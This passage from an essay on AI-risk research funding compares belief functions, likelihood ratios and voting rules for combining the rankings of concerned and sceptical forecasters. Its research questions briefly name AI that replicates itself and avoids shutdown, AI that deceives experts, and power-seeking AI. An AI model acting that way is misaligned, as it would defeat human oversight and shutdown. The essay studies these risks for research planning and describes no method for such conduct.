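The table shows how the concerned and sceptical groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study could, in principle, have the same Belief in catastrophe. It uses their approximate estimates from the start of the project.

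| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

These figures are invented, and Lohn thinks the groups' actual arguments point to different Beliefs. If the figures did represent the groups' views, the groups would agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. The best research for settling their dispute might then test the sceptics' reasons for confidence, such as their view that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

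The method can also distinguish between two people who give the same probability. Someone with 25% evidence for catastrophe and 75% against has no ignorance left to reduce. Someone with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance also gives a probability of 25%, but may have far more to learn. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

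The answers would still be personal judgements, and combining them causes further problems. Suppose two independent experts put the evidence for catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they count the rest as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they count the rest as evidence against catastrophe, one common rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always best. The percentages also don't show which study would reduce the ignorance, so a funder would have to ask the experts separately.

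### Evidence that both sides would accept

A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence replies to Narayanan and Kapoor from the viewpoint of someone worried that AI could cause human extinction. The writer agrees that policy should generally rest on established science, partly because looser standards could allow bad policies such as vaccine bans. But people can do science together without agreeing on their starting probabilities. They can agree on what would count as strong evidence and collect enough of it to outweigh their initial differences.

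The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A forecaster updates by multiplying:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The table applies this to the concerned group's median of 20% and the sceptical group's 0.12%.

| Likelihood ratio | Concerned estimate | Sceptical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% |
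| 100 | 96% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 92% |

Two people could agree that a study might produce evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, and both want to fund it, while expecting to still disagree about the risk afterwards. Only much stronger evidence, or many independent pieces of evidence, would bring their estimates close together.

The two camps may also disagree about the ratio. For a finding by evaluators that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, the forecasts of Yael, the concerned participant in the median pair, imply a ratio of about 1.5, while the sceptics' median forecasts imply about 10. The camps need to work out why they would interpret this finding so differently before they can use it as common evidence.

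Evidence has settled some earlier disputes. Planned Obsolescence notes that people used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human approving each step. Developers have since done all three.

Scientific agreement can take a long time, though. Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet in 1896, about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. AI is changing fast enough to disrupt even short studies. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When METR began studying tools from late 2025, the same design no longer worked, because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI.

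## Directing research money without a shared model

Scientific agreement about AI risk may come too late to help anyone decide what to study this year. A funder could instead pay for research that every model ranks highly, without first settling the probabilities.

A question that ranks high in every model is worth studying whichever model turns out to be right, so a funder can support it without waiting for a shared probability. That agreement may never come. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, eight weeks of argument barely changed either group's estimates. The funder also avoids comparing one model's numbers with another's, which is hard because studies of AI risk define catastrophe differently. A ranking compares questions within a single model, so the models don't need a common definition.

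William Probert and colleagues make the same argument for epidemics in *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* (2022). Two models may both project "hospitalised cases" but count them differently, so averaging their figures could mislead. Outliers can also distort an average. In one of their examples, four models predict outcomes of 0, 10, 20 and 200. One policy is best if the outcome is below 25, and another if it is 25 or more. The first policy is best under three of the models, but the second is best under the average, 57.5. Probert and colleagues therefore rank the policies within each model and combine the rankings as votes.

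### Rules for combining rankings

Two simple rules look for questions that no model ranks low:

- Shared top group: fund only questions that are in every model's top three, for example. If there are none, fund nothing or widen the group.
- Best worst rank: find each question's lowest position in any model, and fund the question whose lowest position is highest.

If the funder keeps widening the top group until a question appears in it under every model, that question is also the one whose lowest rank across the models is highest. Under either rule, one eccentric model can rule out a question by ranking it last.

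Probert and colleagues tested four rules from elections:

- First-past-the-post: the option with the most first choices wins.
- Borda count: with seven options, a first choice earns seven points, a second choice six, and so on down to one. The option with the most points wins.
- Alternative vote: if no option has more than half of the first choices, remove the one with the fewest and pass its votes to each voter's next choice. Repeat until one has a majority.
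- Coombs method: this works like the alternative vote, but each round removes the option with the most last places.

First-past-the-post counts only first-place rankings. Borda uses the whole ranking, so an option that most models rank first can still lose if the others rank it very low. Coombs tends to favour options that few models rank very low, which suits a funder looking for common ground.

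### Tests with noisy and biased models

Probert and colleagues first applied these four rules to simulations of a foot-and-mouth outbreak in a British county. They used four models to compare five policies. Because the results depended partly on chance, they used 100 runs of each policy in each model and turned them into 400 votes.

The winning policy was the same under all four rules, but it depended on the goal. Vaccinating animals within 10 km of infected farms won when the goal was to cull the fewest cattle, and culling animals within 3 km won when the goal was to end the outbreak quickly. The culling policy came first in 55.9% of votes on speed and last in 56.4% of votes on cattle culled, so a funder would have to choose the goal before counting any votes.

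Safer burials ranked first in 22 of the 37 Ebola models and won under all four voting rules. Under the Borda rule they won narrowly, with 197 points to 191 for reducing transmission in the community. Averaging the models' projected cases instead put reducing community transmission first. The paper's abstract says averaging and voting agreed in both cases, but its results and discussion sections report this difference.

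The researchers then added models that ranked the options at random. Random votes spread fairly evenly across the options, so they mostly cancel out. First-past-the-post was the least affected and Borda generally the most. In the foot-and-mouth test, every rule still made its original choice more than 60% of the time with ten random models for every real one.

Biased models, which always put the same option first, could distort the result more, but mainly when they favoured an option that was already popular. When four foot-and-mouth models were used and the goal was a short outbreak, one or two biased models were enough to change the winner. Borda was again the most easily swayed and, according to the abstract, Coombs was the most resistant. For AI risk, this suggests that a funder should worry less about including a few poor models than about including several that repeat the same popular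 argument.

Few AI risk models could rank a full list of uncertainties, because each one leaves some out. These tests avoided that problem. Probert and colleagues excluded a fifth foot-and-mouth model because it had simulated only four of the five policies, and they knew of no voting method for voters who can rank only some of the options.

### Seven questions and two voters

The medians published by Rosenberg and colleagues are enough for a small trial of all these rules. The seven questions below are each group's top four by percent of maximum, with one question on both lists. They exclude the 2070 growth question, the repeated version of the replication question, and the two questions about whether superforecasters or alignment researchers will change their minds, which a research grant could hardly answer. For each of the seven, the funder would pay for research on the question's subject.

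| Subject | Concerned, % of maximum | Sceptical, % of maximum | Concerned and sceptical ranks, % of maximum | Concerned and sceptical ranks, raw value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between major powers | 2.04 | 0.00 | 1, 7 | 1, 6 |
| Theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51 | 0.01 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 |
| AI that can replicate and avoid shutdown | 1.35 | 0.90 | 3, 1 | 2, 4 |
| US and China in an AI safety body | 0.71 | 0.03 | 4, 5 | 5, 3 |
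| Developers disabling a power-seeking AI | 0.38 | 0.04 | 5, 4 | 4, 2 |
| AI that can deceive experts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 6, 3 | 6, 5 |
| Technology able to cause extinction | 0.00 | 0.45 | 7, 2 | 7, 1 |

Each group casts one vote. The next table shows the winners, with an average of the two groups' values for comparison. When two questions tie for last place under Coombs, both are eliminated.

| Rule | Winner by percent of maximum | Winner by raw value |
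|---|---|---|
| In both top threes | Replication | None |
| Best worst rank | Replication | Replication and power-seeking tie |
| Borda | Replication | Replication and power-seeking tie |
| Coombs | Replication | Power-seeking |
| First-past-the-post | War and replication tie | War and lethal technology tie |
| Alternative vote | War and replication tie | War and lethal technology tie |
| Average value | Replication | War |

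When the questions are ranked by percent of maximum, replication is the clear winner under the Borda count. It gets 12 points, five from the concerned group and seven from the sceptics, and no other question gets more than eight. First-past-the-post and the alternative vote can't produce a winner because the two groups have different first choices. They are poor rules for two groups because they eliminate any compromise that neither group ranks first.

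With raw belief-shift values, the winner depends on the voting rule. Replication and power-seeking tie under Borda, with ten points each. Coombs first removes lethal technology and the alignment solution, then deception and war, then the safety body and replication, which leaves power-seeking. Breaking the ties by coin toss instead of removing both items could give a different winner. Averaging the raw values effectively lets the concerned group decide alone, because its value for war is about 640 times the sceptics' highest value, which is for lethal technology.

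Replication does worse on raw values because the sceptics' published median for it is so low. The value for a single sceptic holding the group's median views would be about 80 times higher. With that figure, replication would win under the first four rules in the table. The funder's choice can therefore depend on how someone summarises 11 people's answers.

### A budget for three grants

Most funders can pay for more than one project. If this funder had three equal grants, it would choose replication, war and the alignment solution using Borda by percent of maximum. Using the best worst rank, it would choose replication, the safety body and power-seeking. It could also fund the shared favourite and then let each group choose one project.

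| Projects funded | Concerned total, % of maximum | Sceptical total, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Replication, war, alignment solution | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Replication, safety body, power-seeking | 2.44 | 0.97 |
| Replication, war, lethal technology | 3.39 | 1.35 |

The third set is better for both groups than the second. The safety body and power-seeking are compromises that neither group values much. Once the funder has paid for the one question both groups care about, dividing the remaining money works better than searching for more agreement.

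These totals are rough, because adding the percentages ignores overlap between the questions and each median may come from a different person. No grant would fully answer any of these questions, either. But the conclusion doesn't depend on small differences, because the sceptics' values fall steeply after their top few questions.

### Cost and tractability

A rank doesn't show what research would cost, how much it could reveal, or how large the benefit would be. Measured as a percent of maximum, the sceptics' second choice in the list is worth half as much to them as their first, and their fourth is worth less than a twentieth as much, but a Borda count takes off one point for each step down.

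Suppose a $10 million programme of tests would provide half the value of answering the replication question, and a $1 million study would provide a fifth of the value of answering the lethal technology question. For the sceptics, the tests would be worth 0.045% of maximum per million dollars and the study 0.09%. They would therefore prefer to fund the study, even though they rank the replication question first.

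The funder could avoid this by asking people to rank budgeted proposals instead of questions. Each camp would estimate how much a project is likely to change its beliefs, and the funder would divide that estimate by the project's cost. The camps might disagree about whether a project would work, but they could often settle that with a pilot study, which is much easier than settling the probability of extinction.

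A cheap study that reliably moves everyone's estimate of AI risk may still not change any policy. The funder should therefore ask each camp what it would do differently after each possible result, and reject projects for which neither camp has an answer.

### Sceptics who would rather keep the money

Someone can rank a question first and still think it isn't worth paying to answer. If a sceptic's estimate of the risk is far below the level that would justify any safeguard, no likely answer will change what they want done. A funder would therefore be wrong to read the sceptic's ranking as support for funding the research.

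Not all the sceptics in the two-group study thought this way. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise to 1% if evaluators found that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown, so that finding could change what some sceptics support. But the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance by 2030, which limits how much they should pay to look for it.

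A better vote would have funders state the most they would pay for each study, as well as rank the studies. Suppose a study costs $10 million and is worth up to $9 million to a foundation concerned about AI risk and up to $2 million to a sceptical one. Neither would pay for it alone, but both would gain if the first contributed $8.5 million and the second $1.5 million. This needs much less agreement than a rule under which every funder must think the study worth its full cost. However, each foundation would have a reason to understate the study's value so that the other paid more, so the method would work best between funders who expect to cooperate again.

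Asking both groups what they would pay to have each question answered would also show when they have no shared priorities. If the sceptics would pay nothing for an answer to any of the seven questions, the funder should stop describing its programme as common ground and defend it using the concerned group's estimates.

### Models that share an error

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when one group of researchers built them all or when their builders copied each other's assumptions. Of the 22 Ebola models that ranked safer burials first, 17 were almost bound to agree, because the researchers had represented the interventions in the same way in all 17.

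If those 17 models shared one vote, there would be 21 votes. Reducing community transmission would then win under first-past-the-post, with ten first choices to six for safer burials. The original result therefore depended on counting near-copies separately.

The AI timelines models would raise the same problem. Adding one copy of the concerned group to the seven-question vote gives the concerned side two of the three votes, so war wins under first-past-the-post, the alternative vote and Coombs. By percent of maximum, replication still wins under Borda with two concerned votes against one sceptical vote, but it ties with war at three concerned votes and loses at four. Copies don't change the best worst rank, because they add no new low positions.

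That is a point in favour of Borda here, although biased models swayed it more easily than the other rules in the epidemic tests. Replication has a large lead in this example, whereas the top two Ebola interventions were almost tied.

Probert and colleagues suggest recalculating the result without each model in turn, and note that a funder could give related models less weight. For AI risk, a funder should leave out a whole family of models at a time, because removing one of five related models would leave four with the same mistake. Deciding which models belong together would take judgement, but the funder could publish its groupings and let other people try their own.

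None of this helps if every family of models has the same flaw, such as leaving out the possibility of a lasting ban on AI research. Some money should therefore go to questions that no existing model includes, which the funder will have to choose without a ranking.

### Questions that divide the camps

Funding by agreement could also neglect the questions that would do most to settle the argument. One crux question in the two-group study was whether the computing power needed for leading performance in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups saw that as a likely sign of AI improving itself. The question ranked second only to replication in raw value for reducing disagreement between the median pair. But its median belief-shift value was just 0.06% of maximum for the concerned group and practically zero for the sceptics, so a rule based on each group's own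 ranking would almost never choose it.

The question of whether alignment has a solution may matter too, even though only the concerned group would learn much from the answer. Finding out would widen the expected disagreement between the median pair. But if the concerned group is right about the danger, the answer may be among the most useful things anyone could learn, and a funder who required every camp's approval would never pay for the research.

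The funder could respond by keeping separate budgets for shared and disputed questions. It could choose the disputed ones by their value of discrimination, or let each camp spend its own share as in the three-grant example. The conflict is also smaller than it could be, at least in this study, because replication is both the best compromise by percent of maximum and the question most likely to narrow the disagreement, though only slightly.

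A shared question also makes it harder for either camp to dismiss an unwelcome result, if both have agreed beforehand on the test and what each result would mean. A camp has less reason to accept a finding from a study that only its opponents wanted.

### Who writes the list

The person who chooses the questions can change the winner without changing anyone's opinions. By raw value, replication and power-seeking tie under both Borda and the best worst rank. Adding one question that has no chance of winning is enough to break the tie:

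| Question added to the seven | Borda points for replication | Borda points for power-seeking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute version of the replication question | 12 | 11 | Replication |
| One-hour version of the question about US AI regulation | 11 | 12 | Power-seeking |

The concerned group ranks the first added question between replication and power-seeking, which moves power-seeking down a place, while the sceptics rank it below both. The sceptics rank the second added question between the two, which moves replication down a place, while the concerned group ranks it below both. Choosing the question whose worst rank is best gives the same two winners, replication with the first addition and power-seeking with the second. An organiser who knew the likely rankings could get either result by choosing which extra question to include.

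An organiser could also shape the list without meaning to. Most of the ideas in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview study came from people who were already worried about AI, so sceptics had fewer of their own questions to vote for. The breadth of each topic causes a similar problem. A supporter of alignment research can give it only a first choice if the organiser lists "alignment" as one topic, but can fill a whole top ten with it if the organiser splits it into ten.

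To limit this, the funder could let each camp nominate the same number of questions, merge near-duplicates before anyone votes, and repeat the calculation with each question left out. Replication wins under Borda by percent of maximum whichever of the other six questions the funder removes, so that result is fairly robust to small changes to the list. The raw-value tie is not, and the funder should treat the two tied questions as equal and choose between them on cost.

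### What risk modellers propose

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed a method for using risk models to decide what to investigate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies it mainly to cyberattacks. The models estimate the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. Experts give a best guess and a range for each input, and a simulation combines them into a range of yearly damage.

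They argue that researchers should run the experiments with the most "value of information", by which they mean those that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. They suggest two ways to find them. One is a sensitivity analysis, which can show which input's uncertainty most affects the upper end of the risk. The other is to look for the disagreement between experts that has the largest effect on the result.

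Murray and colleagues expect the second approach to favour research on quantities at first because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. If an attack has a 50% chance of success, raising that probability can at most double the estimated damage. An expert who thinks there are 20 times as many attackers as the others do can raise the estimate 20-fold. That may be a good reason to research the number of attackers, but one expert's extreme guess could then determine how the research budget is spent.

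This method is close to what a funder needs, but it measures uncertainty about the risk instead of the value of a better decision, so a funder who followed it could pay for research that wouldn't change any policy. It also ranks inputs within one model at a time and has no rule for combining the rankings from rival models.

The work is also slow, since building one model can take experts up to a month working part-time. Murray and colleagues therefore tried using a language model to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely followed those of only one of two human groups, so the human groups also differed from each other. A funder should be wary of treating the five simulated experts as five independent opinions, because they all come from the same language model and may share its errors.

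The ranges that experts give cover uncertainty about the average outcome, not the full spread of possible outcomes. Murray and colleagues say this probably understates risks with a small chance of enormous harm, and they recommend modelling those risks separately. A research ranking based on the main model alone could miss the uncertainties behind these risks.

Malcolm Murray also helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the paper from the workshop that welcomed agreement on the order of interventions. It argues that different uses need different standards of evidence. A regulator setting a limit on acceptable risk may need a cautious upper estimate, but rough estimates may be enough to identify the most important uncertainties. This supports ranking research without settling the probabilities.

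The workshop paper also suggests testing whether a model ranks its inputs in the same order when different experts supply the estimates. A stable order would show that the model is internally consistent, though it could still be wrong. This test should come before combining different models' rankings by vote, because there is little point in combining rankings that change with the choice of experts.

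The paper leaves open how to combine the models. It mentions giving more weight to models with better predictive records, as weather forecasters do, but acknowledges that nobody can check forecasts of catastrophic AI risk against past catastrophes. It lists methods for combining results and reporting disagreement as research priorities. Voting rules could help because they don't need a track record, but someone would still have to decide how many votes each model gets.

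### What funders say they do

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, says its grantmakers often predict the outcomes of their grants to test and improve their judgement. This use of forecasting differs from asking rival camps what to study. A grantmaker can accurately predict that a project will publish its results on time without knowing whether those results will matter.

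Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which had a deadline in February 2026, sought AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. The foundation wanted forecasts to be "action-guiding". It said that a rise in a candidate's chance of winning an election from 45% to 60%, for example, has no clear policy implications for most people, and that forecasts of what would happen under a particular policy would often be more relevant. This distinction is much the same as the one between belief-shift value and decision value.

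The foundation planned to judge proposals by their chance of success and their possible effect on high-stakes decisions, neither of which a rank captures. The main criteria did not include whether a project would be useful to people with very different estimates of AI risk. A funder could easily add that requirement by asking one worried reviewer and one sceptical reviewer what they would do after each likely result.

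Coefficient Giving had planned to award $8–10 million through this request. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer proposals than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, though the foundation says it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, argues that if forecasting were very useful, funders would mostly pay for forecasting teams or for markets on important questions, but that the money has instead gone to platforms and tools. This objection doesn't apply directly to a small survey of what each camp would learn from. Still, if the funder would make the same grants without the survey, the money would be better spent on research.

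A funder could test whether the two camps' rankings are useful by choosing its grants before seeing the rankings, then recording any changes it makes afterwards. Each camp could also predict how far a study's results would move its estimate, and give a new estimate when the study ends. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers already record predictions about their grants, so this would be a small addition. After several rounds, the funder would know whether research that both camps rank highly changes their estimates, and whether the rankings changed its grants.
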